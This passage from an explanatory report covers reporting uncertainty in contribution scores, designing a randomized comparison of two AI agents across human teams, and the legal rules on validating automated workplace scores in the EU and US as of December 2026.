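Reporting a score's uncertainty can change a decision. Suppose two employees score 60 and 52, and each score has a standard error of 6. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 8.5, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 25. A manager who sees only the scores would probably promote the first person, but one who also sees the interval should look for other evidence, because the second person may contribute more.

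How much certainty a firm needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. If a trial suggests that an AI agent saves 8 hours a month, with an interval from 2 to 14, and its licence costs the equivalent of 5 hours, the firm can reasonably buy it for a month and keep measuring. If the estimate were of an employee's contribution, the same uncertainty would be a good reason not to dismiss them.

When two people always work together, the data may support only a joint score. In the earlier example, A and B produced 10 as a pair and 15 with C, so the software should report 10 for A and B together and 5 for C. If it reports 3 for A and 7 for B, a manager might lay off A, although nothing in the data supports that split. With a joint score, the manager would see that the data don't separate A's contribution from B's. The firm could have them work apart for a while, or give them a joint bonus to divide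 equally.

### Two AI agents in several human teams

AI agents are easier to test than people because a firm can copy them, freeze them at one version and assign them at random. Jarmak's review of coding agents concludes that many apparent failures of a model come from the system around it, such as its memory, its permissions or the software that retrieves files. The firm should therefore keep that system the same as well as the model, and start every copy with the same memory.

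Suppose a firm wants to compare agents X and Y in four human teams. Each team does the same 40 tasks. For each team separately, a random draw decides which 20 tasks it does with X and which 20 with Y, and in what order. Reviewers score the results from 0 to 100 without knowing which agent took part. A simple model of a result is

result = overall average + agent effect + team effect + interaction + error

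The interaction is the part of a result that comes from how well a particular agent suits a particular team. The table shows hypothetical averages.

| Team | With X | With Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| 2 | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| 3 | 55 | 57 | −2 |
| 4 | 51 | 61 | −10 |
| Average | 62 | 60 | 2 |

**The agent effect** is the average difference between X and Y across the four teams, and X is better by 2. If the standard deviation of results within a team is 15, the 95% interval for the effect in these teams is about −3 to 7, so the experiment does not show which agent is better overall.

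**The team effect** is the difference between teams' averages across both agents. Team 1 averages 68 and team 4 averages 56. The comparison is fair to the extent that the teams had the same tasks and agents, but it does not separate the members of team 1 from one another.

**The interaction** is the difference in X's advantage over Y between teams. X's advantage is 12 in team 1 and −10 in team 4. If the agents' true difference were the same in every team, variation this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The firm therefore has good evidence that an agent's value depends on its human partners. The margin of error for one team is about 9, so the results favour X for team 1 and, narrowly, Y for team 4, but they do not show which agent is better for the other two.

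The uncertainty is much greater for a fifth team. If the four teams are a random sample of the firm's teams, the 95% interval for X's average advantage across all such teams is about −14 to 18. The firm would need to test more teams to narrow this interval. More tasks for the same four teams would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between teams.

The experiment also has no baseline without AI, so it cannot show whether either agent is worth having. Each team could do some tasks without AI to provide that baseline. If the firm wanted to divide credit between the agents, it would also need tasks with both present, since X and Y might duplicate each other's work. People may use what they learned from one agent in tasks with the other, and the random order only partly protects against this.

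These results apply to the model versions the firm tested. When a developer releases a new version, the firm should repeat some of the tasks with both the old and new versions in several teams. A firm that rents a model may have to do this before the supplier withdraws the old version.

### Legal and professional requirements in December 2026

Few legal rules currently require an employer to show that an automated score measures what it is supposed to measure.

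| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employment category | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Requires accuracy and testing, but not explicitly a validity study |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | Not required |
| US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures | Still in the regulations when last reported, with repeal proposed | Required only when a procedure has an adverse impact on a protected group |
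| US professional testing standards | Voluntary | Expected for each intended use |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems for promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, so it would cover many automated contribution scores. The rules for this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

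When the Act's rules apply, they will require an appropriate level of accuracy and testing against measures chosen in advance, but it is less clear how much evidence of validity this implies. If a supplier sells a tally of code changes as an appraisal tool, a regulator could reasonably demand more than an accurate count. However, the Act does not specify a test such as whether the tally predicts the output of new teams.

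Some EU rules already apply. The AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, which would rule out many scores based on facial expressions in meetings. The amended Act (marked-up version published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026) leaves data protection law in force, and that law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In Germany, Cornelißen notes, an employer also needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology capable of monitoring performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. The works council could therefore block a bad score, but it doesn't have to apply any statistical test.

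The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps. According to *A window of opportunity at risk*, it requires them to be open about how their algorithms manage work and to have humans make or review decisions with major consequences. A reviewer may catch an obvious mistake, but one who sees only the score has little basis for overruling it.

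EU countries had until 2 December to put the directive into national law. Progress was slow in August, when Szabová (2026) reported in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the main Czech provisions were expected to take effect on 1 January 2027. Workers' protection may therefore differ between countries for some time.

The US rules come closest to demanding evidence of validity. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978, and they cover promotion and retention as well as hiring. If a procedure has an adverse impact, the employer must show its validity in one of three ways:

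- **Criterion-related validity:** data show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance.
- **Content validity:** the procedure contains a representative sample of important parts of the job.
- **Construct validity:** the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well.

Agencies generally suspect adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a contribution score leads a firm to promote 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio is 60%, and the firm would normally have to show that the score is valid. Because the Guidelines mainly protect against discrimination, the firm would not have to show this if the rates were 20% and 18%, even if the score were random.

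If a criterion-related study uses managers' ratings as its standard, a score can pass because it reproduces the managers' mistakes.

In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the validation requirement unlawful. It argued that an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to achieve a legitimate aim, and that the Guidelines demand far more, including 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study. It also argued that this burden pushes employers towards racial quotas. In September, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, by the former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), Burrows (2026), defended the law's basic question about any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

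The opinion did not itself change the regulations. A lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, pointed out that the Guidelines remained codified and that employees could still sue over practices with an adverse impact. By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules, but those rules still require federal employment practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis.

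Repeal would not affect the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which call for evidence to support each intended use of a score. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology publishes similar principles for personnel selection. Neither document is legally binding, but a firm buying an automated score can write their requirements into the contract and ask the supplier for the evidence before using the score on its staff.
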